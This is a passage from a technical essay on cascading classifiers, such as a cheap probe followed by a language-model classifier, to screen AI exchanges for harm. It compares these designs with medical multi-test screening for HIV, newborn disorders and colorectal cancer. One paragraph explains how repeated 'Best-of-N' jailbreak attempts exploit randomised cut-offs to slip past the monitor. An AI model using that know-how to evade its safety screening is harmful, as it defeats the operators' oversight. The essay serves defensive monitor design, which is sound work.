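If A's scores are also normal, with averages 2 standard deviations apart compared with 3 for B, and the overall false positive rate is set to 0.1%, the condition holds when A's cut-off is 0.96 and B's is 2.52. A then has a false positive rate of 16.9% and a sensitivity of 85.1%, while B has 0.59% and 68.5%. A relative change of 1% in either classifier's false positive rate changes its sensitivity by about 0.18% in relative terms. Together they catch 58% of harmful exchanges.

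| Rule, at an overall false positive rate of 0.1% | Sensitivity | Share of traffic B must check |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 14% | none |
| B alone | 46% | all |
| Best OR | 48% | nearly all |
| Best AND | 58% | 17% |
| Best weighted sum of both scores | 70% | all |

The AND cascade catches more than B alone while running B on only a sixth of the traffic. It catches more because A removes most of B's false alarms, which lets the operator lower B's cut-off from 3.09 to 2.52 without exceeding the budget. If an operator adds a first stage but leaves the second stage's cut-off unchanged, false alarms fall but so does sensitivity.

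The OR rule does poorly because both classifiers' false positives count toward the same small limit. The best OR rule sets A's false positive rate at only 0.01%, where A catches about 4% of harmful exchanges. At an overall false positive rate of 10%, however, the best OR rule catches 97.2% of harmful exchanges and the best AND rule catches 96.8%. AND is therefore better only under strict limits, which are usual when harm is rare and flags are burdensome.

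A different formula shows how lenient the first stage should be. For a given cost ratio, and leaving out the cost of computing, the best cut-off for A under the AND rule is where

slope(A) = (1 − p) / (p × R) × fpr(B) / sens(B)

The last factor accounts for the fact that most of A's false alarms never become false alarms of the whole screen. In the example it is about 1/116, which lowers the target slope for A from 106 to 0.92, close to the slope of 1 at which J is highest. Setting A's cut-off to maximise J would give almost the same sensitivity, which fits Smits's defence of J for screening tests that lead only to a further examination. The match is partly luck, since it depends on B and R.

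Tuning each classifier as though it were used alone is far worse. With R = 100, the single-classifier rule would set A's cut-off at 3.30 and B's at 3.04. The AND rule would then raise less than one false alarm per million exchanges but catch only about 5% of harmful exchanges.

The face detector of Viola and Jones had 38 stages, each with its own cut-off. *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers* (Luo, 2005) applied to that detector two methods that adjust all the cut-offs jointly, and reports that one of them greatly improved it. A related patent, *Classifier Performance* (Luo, 2008), describes a search of this kind. It tries a small change to each stage's cut-off and measures how much the detection rate and false positive rate of the whole cascade change. When the search is reducing false alarms, it keeps the change that loses the fewest detections per false alarm removed. When it is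 allowing more false alarms, it keeps the change that gains the most detections per false alarm added. A second optimisation step then refines the results. The condition for A and B describes the point at which such a search can make no further improvement. The search doesn't need the stages to be independent, because it measures the whole cascade on data.

### Ranking by likelihood ratio

The weighted sum in the table beats the AND rule by almost 12 points, and no other rule can do better with the same two scores. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, the most sensitive rule for any limit on the false positive rate flags results in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches the limit.

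Flagging a certain kind of result raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, and its likelihood ratio is the sensitivity gained per unit of false positive rate added. If a rule flags one kind of result and leaves out another with a higher ratio, flagging fewer of the first and more of the second raises sensitivity at the same false positive rate. The only rule that can't be improved this way flags results in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until it reaches the limit on the false positive rate.

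*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) applies the lemma to classifiers that output only yes or no. Two such classifiers have four possible joint results, listed below for the running example under conditional independence.

| Result | Share of harmful items | Share of harmless items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 85.5% | 0.005% | 17,100 |
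| Only B flags | 4.5% | 0.095% | 47 |
| Only A flags | 9.5% | 5.0% | 1.9 |
| Neither flags | 0.5% | 94.9% | 0.005 |

The operator should flag every result whose likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999 / R. At R = 100, only a double flag qualifies, which is the AND rule. At R = 1,000, a flag from B alone also qualifies, so the operator should flag whatever B flags. At R = 9,999, the threshold is 1 and the ratio for a flag from A alone is just above it, which is why the OR rule has the highest J.

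There are sixteen ways to turn two verdicts into one, but only five can be optimal here: the three just named, plus flagging nothing and flagging everything. Barreno and colleagues prove that AND and OR are always among the optimal rules if the classifiers are conditionally independent and each is better than chance.

Without independence, both can fail. In one of their examples, the second classifier is slightly better than chance, flagging 42.5% of positive cases and 40% of negative ones. But a flag from the first classifier alone is stronger evidence of a positive case than flags from both, so the best rules count the second classifier's flag as a reason not to flag. Something similar would happen with A and B if A flagged every harmless exchange that B flags. The exchanges flagged by B alone would then all be harmful, but the AND rule would not flag them.

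Scores carry more information than verdicts. For conditionally independent classifiers, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ones, so their logarithms add. For a normal score x with averages s standard deviations apart, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is s × x − s²/2. The best rule for the example therefore flags an exchange when

2 × score(A) + 3 × score(B)

exceeds a single cut-off. The sum works like one classifier with a separation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.61 standard deviations. For a false positive rate of 0.1% the cut-off is 11.1, and the sensitivity is 70%.

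The AND rule can pass an exchange that is much more likely to be harmful than one it flags. Suppose one exchange scores 0.9 on A and 5 on B. That pair of scores is about 30,000 times more common among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones, but the AND rule passes the exchange because its A score is just below the cut-off of 0.96. The rule flags another exchange that scores 1.0 on A and 2.6 on B, a pair only 27 times more common among harmful exchanges. The weighted sum flags the first exchange and passes the second.

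The weighted sum needs B's score for every exchange, which takes 101 million units in the running example, against about 18 million for the best AND cascade. A cascade can avoid most of that by running B only on the exchanges A escalates, and it can still judge those by the weighted sum instead of by B's score alone. The table below compares these two ways of judging escalated exchanges, with the later cut-off adjusted each time to keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1%.

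| Escalation rate | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units used, in millions | 6 | 11 | 18 | 31 | 101 |
| Sensitivity, B's score decides | 53% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 46% |
| Sensitivity, weighted sum decides | 55% | 62% | 66% | 68% | 70% |

At the AND rule's best escalation rate, switching to the sum raises sensitivity from 58% to 66%, which closes about two thirds of the gap to the full sum. The switch uses no extra computing, since A's score already exists. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use this design in their final system, which averages the probe's score with the second classifier's on escalated exchanges.

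Sensitivity also changes little with the escalation rate when B's score decides. Cutting the rate from 17% to 10% lowers sensitivity by one percentage point and saves about 40% of the computing. An operator who pays for B's runs should therefore set A's cut-off somewhat higher than the one calculated without computing costs.

All these gains assume independence, and correlation between the scores reduces them quickly. If the two scores have the same correlation c within each class, the best possible sum has a separation of

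√((13 − 12c) / (1 − c²))

If the two scores have a correlation of 0.3 within each class, the best rule catches 55% of harmful outputs instead of 70%. At 0.5 it catches 49%, barely more than B alone, and no AND cascade can catch more. At a correlation of two thirds, A adds nothing, and above that its best weight is negative, as with the second classifier of Barreno and colleagues. An operator should therefore measure this correlation before expecting a cascade to improve detection.

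### The two cut-offs of the band rule

If B is a prompted language model, it may return only a verdict, which leaves no second score to add. The likelihood-ratio rule then applies one of two cut-offs to A's score, a low one if B flags the exchange and a much higher one if B doesn't. B's verdict matters only when A's score falls between the two cut-offs, so the operator can run B only on those exchanges, which is the band rule. If A's score and B's verdict are conditionally independent, this rule loses no accuracy compared with running both classifiers on everything.

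When B's runs cost something, the band should be narrower. Let q be the probability, given A's score, that an exchange is harmful, and let b be the cost of one run of B, measured in false alarms. Passing the exchange has an expected cost of q × R, and flagging it costs 1 − q. Running B costs b plus the expected cost of B's own errors. Comparing the three gives the range in which B is worth running:

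lower limit: q = (b + fpr(B)) / (R × sens(B) + fpr(B))

upper limit: q = (1 − fpr(B) − b) / (1 − fpr(B) + R × (1 − sens(B)))

Böttcher and Felder, following earlier medical work by Pauker and Kassirer, call these limits the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the first, and should treat without testing if it is above the second.

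If R = 1,000 and a false alarm costs as much as 100 runs of B from the running example, the screen should pass exchanges with less than a 0.0012% chance of being harmful, flag those above 0.98%, and send the rest to B. If running B cost nothing, the cut-offs would be 0.0001% and 0.99%. B's cost raises the lower cut-off about elevenfold but barely affects the upper one.

The rule flags an exchange outright even when it is 99% likely to be harmless, because B misses a tenth of harmful exchanges, and at this cost ratio those misses would outweigh the false alarms that B removes. If B missed almost nothing, the upper limit would rise to nearly a 99% probability of harm. A cheap first stage would rarely be that certain, so the band rule would become an ordinary AND cascade.

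Kramár and colleagues set the two cut-offs from data instead. Their simplest version places a band of equal width on either side of the probe's normal cut-off, which they call suboptimal, and their general version lets the two ends move separately. The general version starts from a policy that sends every exchange to the language model, then works inwards from both ends of the probe's ranking. It computes how much the weighted error would change if the probe itself passed the k lowest-scoring exchanges, and how much it would change if the probe flagged the k highest. The two ends don't affect each other, so these changes add. At each step, the method extends whichever end adds less error per language model run avoided. The early steps can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

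This method finds the best pair of cut-offs for each amount of compute, but it uses only the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues note that a trained escalation policy could also use other features of the exchange, and that joint training could make the probe uncertain in the cases where escalation would help. Either might do better, but would make training more complicated.

### Randomising between cut-offs

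A real data set yields a limited number of operating points, and the operator's budget may fall between two of them. *Realisable Classifiers*, by Scott, Niranjan and Prager, proves that choosing at random between two classifiers can reach any point on the straight line between them on the ROC graph. If their false positive rates are 0.3 and 0.5, using each for a random half of the cases gives a rate of 0.4 and a sensitivity that is the average of the two.

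Provost and Fawcett build on the same geometry by drawing the convex hull of all available operating points, the tightest outline around them without dents. A classifier below the hull's upper edge is never the best choice, whatever the base rate and however serious each kind of error is. In the running example, the AND rule, B alone and the OR rule lie on this edge, and A alone lies below it.

Combining evidence works much better than randomising, however. To match the AND rule's false positive rate of 0.005%, an operator using B alone would have to ignore 95% of its flags at random, which would reduce sensitivity to 4.5%, compared with 85.5% under the AND rule.

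A mixture is useful if, for example, the service can tolerate 500 false alarms per million exchanges. The AND cascade raises 50 and B alone raises 1,000. Using B alone on a random 47% of exchanges and the cascade on the rest meets the limit, catches 87.6 harmful exchanges on average, and uses about 51 million units.

Kramár and colleagues plot error against compute for their cascades and use such mixtures to connect the operating points. They also show that an operator who only wants to minimise error never needs a mixture. The possible combinations of error and compute form a polygon, and a linear objective always reaches its minimum at a corner, which corresponds to a single fixed pair of cut-offs. The same is true for any weighted sum of error and compute. Randomising helps only when the operator has to meet a set compute budget exactly.

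Randomising also creates a security problem. Kramár and colleagues cite work on "Best-of-N jailbreaking", in which attackers repeat a request until chance gives them a favourable response. In the mixture above, an exchange that B flags and A does not has a 53% chance of getting through each time. If the service makes a new random draw for each attempt, an attacker who tries five times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

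## Numerical studies of two-test strategies

A different pair of classifiers from the normal-score pair, A and B, might favour a different rule. Medical statisticians have repeated this kind of calculation over many assumed pairs of tests. The question matters in medicine because most diagnoses take more than one test. Fanshawe and colleagues cite a review in which 16 of 22 diagnostic pathways contained several tests. The results of these calculations depend heavily on how the researchers define the best strategy.

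### Comparing whole ROC curves

Ahmed, McClish and Schubert (2011), in *Accuracy and cost comparison in medical testing using sequential testing strategies*, compared the AND, OR and band rules for two tests with normally distributed scores. They varied the correlation between the scores and the ratio of the spreads among healthy and ill patients. For each rule they computed the highest ROC curve achievable with any cut-offs, and they measured cost as the share of patients who need both tests. The band rule's curve was at least as high as the other two in every setting, and its cost was the lowest.

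The result on accuracy follows from how the rules are defined. The band rule becomes the AND rule if its upper cut-off is so high that nobody reaches it, and the OR rule if its lower cut-off is so low that nobody falls below it. So the best band rule is at least as accurate as either.

The result on cost doesn't follow in the same way, and it depends on how common the disease is. The table below gives the most accurate version of each rule for the normal-score A and B when A is run first, errors are independent, and the overall false positive rate is 10%.

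| Rule | Sensitivity | Share needing B, base rate 35% | Share needing B, base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 96.8% | 78% | 67% |
| OR | 97.2% | 79% | 97% |
| Band | 97.7% | 64% | 73% |

At a base rate of 35%, the band rule saves many second tests because A alone flags about half of the harmful items. At 0.01%, harmful items are so rare that flagging them with A alone saves almost no second tests, and the AND rule needs fewer. The band rule can still need fewer second tests than the AND rule if the operator gives up its small lead in sensitivity. With different cut-offs, it matches the AND rule's sensitivity of 96.8% while running B on about 49% of items.

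At the stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, the upper cut-off adds little. The best band rule catches 58.7% of harmful exchanges and the best AND rule 58.3%, at about the same escalation rate.

Ahmed and colleagues also applied the rules to data on diabetes among Pima Indians, using body mass index and blood glucose as the two tests. The best cut-offs for the AND and band rules gave lower false positive rates than those for the OR rule.

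A follow-up paper, *Reducing cost in sequential testing* (Ahmed, Schubert and McClish, 2013), examined how many second tests a clinician could avoid by accepting slightly lower sensitivity. It allowed sensitivity to fall by 0.1% or by 5% of its maximum and looked for the cheapest cut-offs within that tolerance. This changed the ROC curves little but the cost curves a great deal. The 5% tolerance saved tests at low false positive rates, the rates that matter when harm is rare.

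The AND cascade of A and B shows the same effect. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tolerance of 0.1% reduces its escalation rate from about 17% to 15%, and a tolerance of 5% reduces it to 7%. The larger tolerance saves more than half of the computing but misses about three more of every hundred harmful exchanges.

### Choosing by the Youden index

McClish, Wilk and Schubert (2019), in *Choosing between the BP and BN sequential strategies*, compared the OR rule ("believe the positive"), the AND rule ("believe the negative") and single tests by the Youden index (J) at its best cut-offs. A two-test rule ranked first in about 75% of the settings they examined, with AND and OR each best in about half of those.

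The choice between the two often depended on b, the standard deviation of a test's scores among healthy people divided by that among ill people. A large b for the first test tended to favour AND, and a small b seemed to favour OR. The reason is visible in the formula for the ROC curve of a test with normal scores, which *Chapter 6 Binormal model*, part of an online text on ROC analysis, gives as

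sensitivity = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(fpr))

The distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations of the ill group, is a. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At low false positive rates Φ⁻¹(fpr) is a large negative number, so a large b sharply lowers sensitivity. The three tests below all have an area under the curve of 0.92.

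| False positive rate | Sensitivity, b = 0.5 | Sensitivity, b = 1 | Sensitivity, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| 50% | 94% | 98% | 99.9% |

With b = 2, the ill patients' scores lie close together and the healthy patients' scores are widely scattered. A low cut-off then clears half of the healthy patients while missing almost none of the ill, which suits the first stage of an AND cascade. With b = 0.5, some ill patients score far above nearly all the healthy ones. A very high score is then strong evidence of illness by itself, which suits both the OR rule and the band rule. In the example above, the upper cut-off adds little partly because A has b = 1. An operator can find out which case a probe resembles by comparing the spread of its scores on harmful and harmless exchanges.

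The even split between AND and OR may result more from the choice of J than from the tests. Reversing both scores and exchanging the healthy and ill groups turns an AND rule into an OR rule, swaps sensitivity with specificity and replaces each b with 1/b. J stays the same because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. A study that covered values of b above and below 1 evenly, and balanced its other settings in the same way, would therefore have to find an even split.

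By the same symmetry, AND and OR tie exactly when both tests have b = 1. With normally distributed scores, A and B reach a J of 0.886 under either rule, compared with 0.866 for B alone. McClish and colleagues broke such ties by comparing costs, which favoured AND at low prevalence. In the example, at a base rate of 0.01%, AND runs B on 56% of traffic and OR runs it on 98%.

J does not include the base rate, so prevalence could affect only the ties in this study. This is a serious limitation when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, the AND rule with the highest J catches 94 harmful exchanges per million and raises about 53,000 false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the AND rule catches 58 and raises 1,000 false alarms. The highest-J rule therefore raises about 1,500 more false alarms for each additional harmful exchange it catches. However, researchers who use J do not have to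 assign numerical weights to the two kinds of error, which *Chapter 11 CAD optimal operating point*, from the same online text, describes as difficult in practice.

The 75% figure also doesn't reflect the size of each win, which is only 0.02 for the two-test rules in the example. McClish and colleagues concluded that sequences usually increase accuracy but aren't always preferable. They found that the cost threshold for choosing a sequence over a more accurate single test was often quite high.

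### Choosing by net benefit

Böttcher and Felder put the costs into the comparison directly. Let b now stand for the benefit of treating an ill patient, and l for the loss from treating a healthy one. For a disease rare enough that doctors wouldn't treat anyone without a test, the net benefit per person is

p × sens × b − (1 − p) × fpr × l − expected cost of testing

Böttcher and Felder computed the net benefit of each test alone and of every AND, OR and majority combination of up to three tests, in every order, assuming conditional independence. The benefit-cost ratio b / l equals the miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio R, because a missed patient forgoes b and a false alarm causes l.

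Their colorectal cancer example resembles an AI cascade because its first test is cheap and specific. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which looks for blood in the stool, costs $19 and has a sensitivity of 0.733 and a specificity of 0.964. A stool DNA test costs $649 and has a sensitivity of 0.933 and a specificity of 0.898. For the third test, colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera), they assume a cost of $1,400, a sensitivity of 0.887 and a specificity of 0.796. Successful treatment has a benefit of $75,000 after subtracting the cost of treatment.

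The table compares three strategies at a prevalence of 2%, roughly the incidence in Germany by age 80. It applies the paper's test data to 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom have cancer. Each later test runs only if all the earlier ones were positive.

| | FIT alone | FIT, then DNA | FIT, DNA, then colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 1,466 | 1,368 | 1,213 |
| False alarms | 3,528 | 360 | 73 |
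| Cost of testing | $1.9 million | $5.1 million | $7.6 million |
| Best benefit-cost ratio | above 22 | 1.5 to 22 | below 1.5 |

Adding the DNA test means running it on 5,000 people, which costs $3.2 million, equal to the benefit of treating 43 patients. It also means 98 more cancers are missed, but it removes 3,168 false alarms. The gains and losses balance when treating one patient is worth avoiding 3,168 / (98 + 43), or about 22, false alarms. The same calculation for colonoscopy gives 1.5. Böttcher and Felder give these switch points as 20 and 2.33, which don't follow from their table, though the order of the strategies is the same.

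FIT alone is the best choice at high ratios because it is cheap. A majority vote of the three tests would find 95% of cancers with a false positive rate of 3%, both better than FIT, but it would cost about $86 million because everyone would need the DNA test. Böttcher and Felder stress that, in general, a test that is inferior on the ROC graph can still be the best choice when testing costs money.

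Their own cost figures, however, never make FIT alone the best choice. They define the loss from treating a healthy person as any harm to health plus the full $75,000 cost of treatment. The ratio of benefit to loss therefore can't exceed 1, and using all three tests is always best at 2% prevalence. FIT alone would be best only if a false alarm cost less than about $3,300, which is more plausible if a positive result leads to another examination than if it leads to cancer treatment.

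In the other two examples, the best rule changes as disease becomes more common. For prostate cancer, Böttcher and Felder consider two blood markers, hK2 and the ratio of free to total prostate-specific antigen (PSA). At a benefit-cost ratio of 2.85, the best strategies are as follows.

| Probability of cancer before testing | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | No test |
| 12% to 27% | hK2, then PSA if positive (AND) |
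| 27% to 44% | PSA alone |
| 44% to 63% | PSA, then hK2 if negative (OR) |
| Above 63% | Biopsy without testing |

German men have at most a 6.7% chance of developing prostate cancer within ten years, so at this ratio none of them should take either test. Coronary artery disease is much more common among the patients whom doctors test for it. If both errors are equally bad, the AND combination of a heart ultrasound under stress and a CT scan is best up to a disease probability of about 50%, and the OR combination is best above that.

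The paper's tables are more reliable than its text. In the prostate example, a positive hK2 result is 2.32 times as common among ill men as among healthy men, and a positive PSA result is 1.52 times as common. The text swaps these likelihood ratios and wrongly calls PSA the better test for confirming cancer. The general cost formula for an AND sequence of any length is also wrong. It counts the cost of later tests in proportion to negative results, although under the AND rule only a positive result leads to another test. For two tests, the formula leaves out the cost of the second test. The earlier preprint by Böttcher and Felder contains the same formula. Their separate formulas for two and three tests are correct, and the examples need only those.

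### From common diseases to rare harm

The case for the AND rule is considerably stronger at lower base rates. A base rate of 2% is low for medicine but 200 times that of the running example. If the colorectal tests kept their error rates and cost nothing, the switch points between the three strategies would be about 32 and 1.9 at a prevalence of 2%, and about 6,600 and 380 at 0.01%. An operator with a cost ratio of 100 would prefer FIT alone to the two cascades at 2%, and the three-stage cascade at 0.01%.

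However, the price of testing can make screening for a rare cancer not worthwhile. At a prevalence of 0.01%, giving FIT to 10,000 people would cost $190,000 and find 0.73 cancers on average, worth about $55,000 at $75,000 each, so testing wouldn't be worthwhile even if false alarms didn't matter. This conclusion doesn't apply to AI services, because a probe costs far less than $19 per exchange and a harmful answer may do far more than $75,000 of damage.

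Independence is doubtful even in the colorectal example, because the DNA test also detects blood, so a healthy person with a little blood in the stool could test positive on both. If the DNA test confirmed half of FIT's false alarms, roughly as a repeated test did in the stool-test data of Fanshawe and colleagues, the cascade would produce 1,764 false alarms instead of 360. FIT alone would then be best above a ratio of about 12 instead of 22, provided the results among cancer patients were still independent.

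Error rates can also change between populations. Böttcher and Felder warn that their figures for the prostate markers come from men who already had elevated PSA levels, and that the markers may be less accurate in men at lower risk. An AI company faces the same problem if it measures a classifier's error rates on suspicious exchanges and then runs the classifier on all traffic.

The assumption of normal scores matters most at strict cut-offs. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one but has heavier tails. If B's harmless scores followed a logistic distribution with the same average and standard deviation, the false positive rate at the cut-off with the highest J, 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, would be 6.2% instead of 6.7%. At 3.09 standard deviations, the rate would be 0.37% instead of 0.1%, so B would raise about 3,700 false alarms per million exchanges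 instead of 1,000.

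## Disease screening programmes with more than one test

Health services have run two- and three-test screens on hundreds of thousands of people, so researchers can compare the formulas with actual counts. The programmes differ in how common the disease is and in what a positive result leads to, and both affect the choice of rule.

### HIV: how many positive results to require

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2019) recommends an AND rule with three tests for diagnosing HIV. Everyone takes one test, and a negative result ends the process. People who test positive take a different test, and those who are positive again take a third. Only three positives in a row lead to a diagnosis. If the second test is negative, staff repeat the first test and either clear the person or ask them to return. If the third is negative, the result is inconclusive and the person returns after 14 days.

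The rule is strict because a false diagnosis leads to unnecessary lifelong drug treatment and distress for the whole family, according to WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023). WHO therefore wants at least 99% of diagnoses to be correct, which is a target for precision.

The number of tests needed to reach that target depends on the base rate. Each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by the test's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. If errors are independent, the odds after k positive results are

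p / (1 − p) × (sens / fpr)^k

WHO expects each test to have a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity above 98%, according to *Evidence and rationale for using WHO HIV testing strategies and algorithm* (2023), from the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM). If a test only just meets this standard, a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5. A precision of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. These figures give the following limits.

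| Positive results required | Lowest base rate at which precision reaches 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 0.0016% |

WHO previously recommended requiring two positive results in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV and three elsewhere, which meets the table's requirements by a small margin. At the running example's base rate of 0.01%, even three positive results would not be enough.

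WHO now recommends three HIV tests everywhere, because the relevant base rate is the one among people who come for testing. Most people with HIV already know their status and take treatment, so the remaining infections are harder to find. In Malawi, WHO projected that 8.4% of adults would have HIV in 2025 but that only 1.5% of tests would be positive. A successful programme lowers the base rate among the people it tests, so two positive results are no longer enough for a diagnosis.

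The third test costs little. The table below shows modelled results from WHO for 100,000 people.

| Share of tested people with HIV | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses, two tests | 43 | 45 | 47 | 48 |
| False diagnoses, three tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed infections, two tests | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Missed infections, three tests | 120 | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| Precision, two tests | 99.6% | 99.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |
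| Precision, three tests | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Extra cost of the third test | 6.2% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

At a base rate of 10%, the third test avoids about two false diagnoses for each extra infection it misses, compared with 47 at a base rate of 0.5%. The cost also falls, because fewer people reach the third test. At 1%, avoiding a false diagnosis costs about $35. The first test accounts for most of the total cost, since everyone takes it and the later tests aren't much more expensive. When a language model follows a probe, however, the second stage can cost more in total than the first, even though it processes few items.

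Some countries instead used the third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagreed, so two positives out of three were enough for a diagnosis. WHO advises against this. In one study it cites, 123 of 129 false diagnoses came from the tiebreaker.

*Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* (Patel, Ikpe and colleagues, 2022) examined a tiebreaker rule in a household survey of 204,930 people. The first test was positive for 5,103 people, and the full procedure diagnosed 2,958. More elaborate laboratory tests confirmed 2,800 of these diagnoses, so precision was about 94.5%, compared with 54.9% for the first test alone. The later tests removed 93% of the false alarms, but precision was still well below WHO's target.

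The 158 unconfirmed diagnoses are more than we would expect if the tests' errors were independent. The first test wrongly flagged 2,303 people. If the second test and the tiebreaker had each wrongly flagged 2% of them, the most that WHO's standard allows, there would have been about 91 false diagnoses. The tiebreaker can't explain the whole excess, because it produced only 72 diagnoses, right or wrong. At least 86 of the people with unconfirmed diagnoses must therefore have tested positive on both of the first two tests, compared with an expected 46. But only 27 of the 158 were clearly negative in the laboratory. The other 131 had indeterminate results, which the survey counted as negative, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

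Two tests can react falsely to the same uninfected sample because one substance in the blood sets off both. In *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, several simulated pairs missed the 99% target for this reason, although each test was highly specific. WHO asks countries to try candidate tests on the same uninfected blood samples before buying, and to choose ones that rarely err together. Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays*, compiled such trials from 14 countries and found shared false reactions in nine. Some of these may be coincidence rather than evidence of dependence. A typical country compared about ten tests, or 45 pairs, on 230 samples. With a false positive rate of 0.7%, roughly the average, chance alone would produce at least one shared reaction in about 40% of countries.

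The more useful finding is that three pairs of tests reacted to the same uninfected samples in Mali but not in Zambia. The overlap between two classifiers could likewise differ between products, so a measurement made on one product's traffic might not hold for another's.

Patel and colleagues suspect that testers' mistakes also contributed to the false results in Nigeria. The survey trained more than 500 testers, some of whom had never run a rapid test before. *Lessons learnt from assessing and improving accuracy and positive predictive value* (Mpamugo, Iriemenam and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation, reporting that the same sequence of tests had higher sensitivity and specificity in the national reference laboratory than in the field.

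The Nigerian survey could not count missed infections because it assumed that every negative result was correct. *HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa* compared the results at six testing sites with those of a reference laboratory. Sensitivity ranged from 89.5% to 100%. Among 2,786 people, the sites missed eight infections and falsely diagnosed 16. When each site's own procedure was repeated, all six of the missed samples retested were positive, as were eight of the 13 false positives retested. These small numbers suggest that the missed infections were mostly one-off mistakes in testing, while the false positives mostly came from a property of the blood sample. If so, repeating the same tests would catch many of the missed infections but remove fewer of the false positives.

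### Newborn screening: a second test on the same blood spot

Newborn screening is closer to output screening because the diseases are much rarer. Congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disorder of the adrenal glands, affects about one baby in 14,000 to 18,000. Its severe, salt-wasting form can kill within weeks. Laboratories test a spot of blood from the baby's heel for a high level of the hormone 17-hydroxyprogesterone. The first test is usually an immunoassay, which measures the hormone with antibodies. It is quick, but it also reacts to similar hormones, which are common in premature babies.

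Many programmes therefore use an AND cascade. If the immunoassay result is high, the laboratory runs mass spectrometry on the same blood spot, which separates the hormones and measures each one. Mass spectrometry is too slow and expensive to use on every baby, as *Development of Strategies to Decrease False Positive Results in Newborn Screening* explains. The family is told only if the second test is also abnormal, so a false alarm at the first stage only adds laboratory work.

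The savings can be large even when the second test is expensive. For a different group of disorders, *The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* reports that a laboratory screened 142,517 babies in Minnesota, ran 1,618 second tests and found four true cases. The article on false positives cites an estimate that initial follow-up on a false alarm for these disorders costs about $1,500. Contacting every family whose baby was sent for a second test, without running that test, would have wasted about $2.4 million.

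The table below gives results for congenital adrenal hyperplasia from two programmes. *Evaluation of a Two-Tier Screening Pathway for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* (Lai, Srinivasan and Wiley, 2020) reports the first two years of screening in New South Wales. *Evaluation of a New Laboratory Protocol for Newborn Screening* (de Hora, Heather and colleagues, 2022) compares New Zealand's existing rules with a revised version applied to the same four years of data.

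| | New South Wales | New Zealand, existing rules | New Zealand, revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies screened | 202,960 | 232,542 | 232,542 |
| Second tests | 4,218 | 2,403 | 1,906 |
| Cases found | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| False alarms | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Precision | 71% | 10% | 46% |

In the New South Wales programme, the base rate was about 0.005%, half that of the running example. The false positive rate was one in 50,000, close to the rate Axelsson thought an intrusion detector would need. The first stage alone would have raised about 4,200 false alarms at the same cut-off.

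The programme sets this cut-off mainly by workload. It sends the top 2% of each day's results to the second test, along with any result above a fixed level. Adjusting the cut-off for birth weight would have reduced the load from about eight samples a day to five or six, but Lai and colleagues considered the saving insignificant. They chose a simple, lenient first stage because the second had capacity to spare.

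The rule for flagging a sample at the second stage made a large difference to the number flagged. In New South Wales, a high level of 17-hydroxyprogesterone on mass spectrometry would by itself have flagged 241 samples. The programme also required an abnormal ratio between several hormones unless the level was extremely high, which left only 14 babies.

New Zealand's screening programme shows the value of a second test that errs for different reasons from the first. Until 2017, the second test was another immunoassay, run after the laboratory removed some of the interfering hormones. Precision was 1.7%, or about 58 false alarms per true case. Measuring the same hormone by mass spectrometry instead raised precision to 11.1%, or eight false alarms per true case. Both versions were AND cascades, and the new one presumably did better largely because antibodies no longer caused errors at both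 stages.

No programme can rule out missed cases. Lai and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% because nobody had notified them of a missed case. But with only ten cases, a screen with a true sensitivity of 80% would have about a one in nine chance of catching them all. Milder cases can also take years to appear.

New Zealand's longer record runs from 2005 to 2021, when screening found 39 cases and missed ten, all of the milder form. De Hora and colleagues retested stored blood from the missed children, who had been diagnosed between 14 months and nine years of age. Six had first-stage results too low to trigger the second test, mass spectrometry. The other four would have had the second test but still screened negative under the existing rules.

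The revised rules would catch those four. They add a ratio between several hormones to the second stage, along with the level of another hormone, 21-deoxycortisol. They flag a baby if 21-deoxycortisol is high, or if 17-hydroxyprogesterone and the ratio are both abnormal. The second stage therefore contains an OR rule, which accounted for four of the 13 false alarms in the table. Among the 46 cases with usable samples, modelled sensitivity rises from 78% to 87%, though the difference could be due to chance. No second test could raise it further, because the six babies still missed never get one. Only a lower cut-off or a better test at the first stage could find them.

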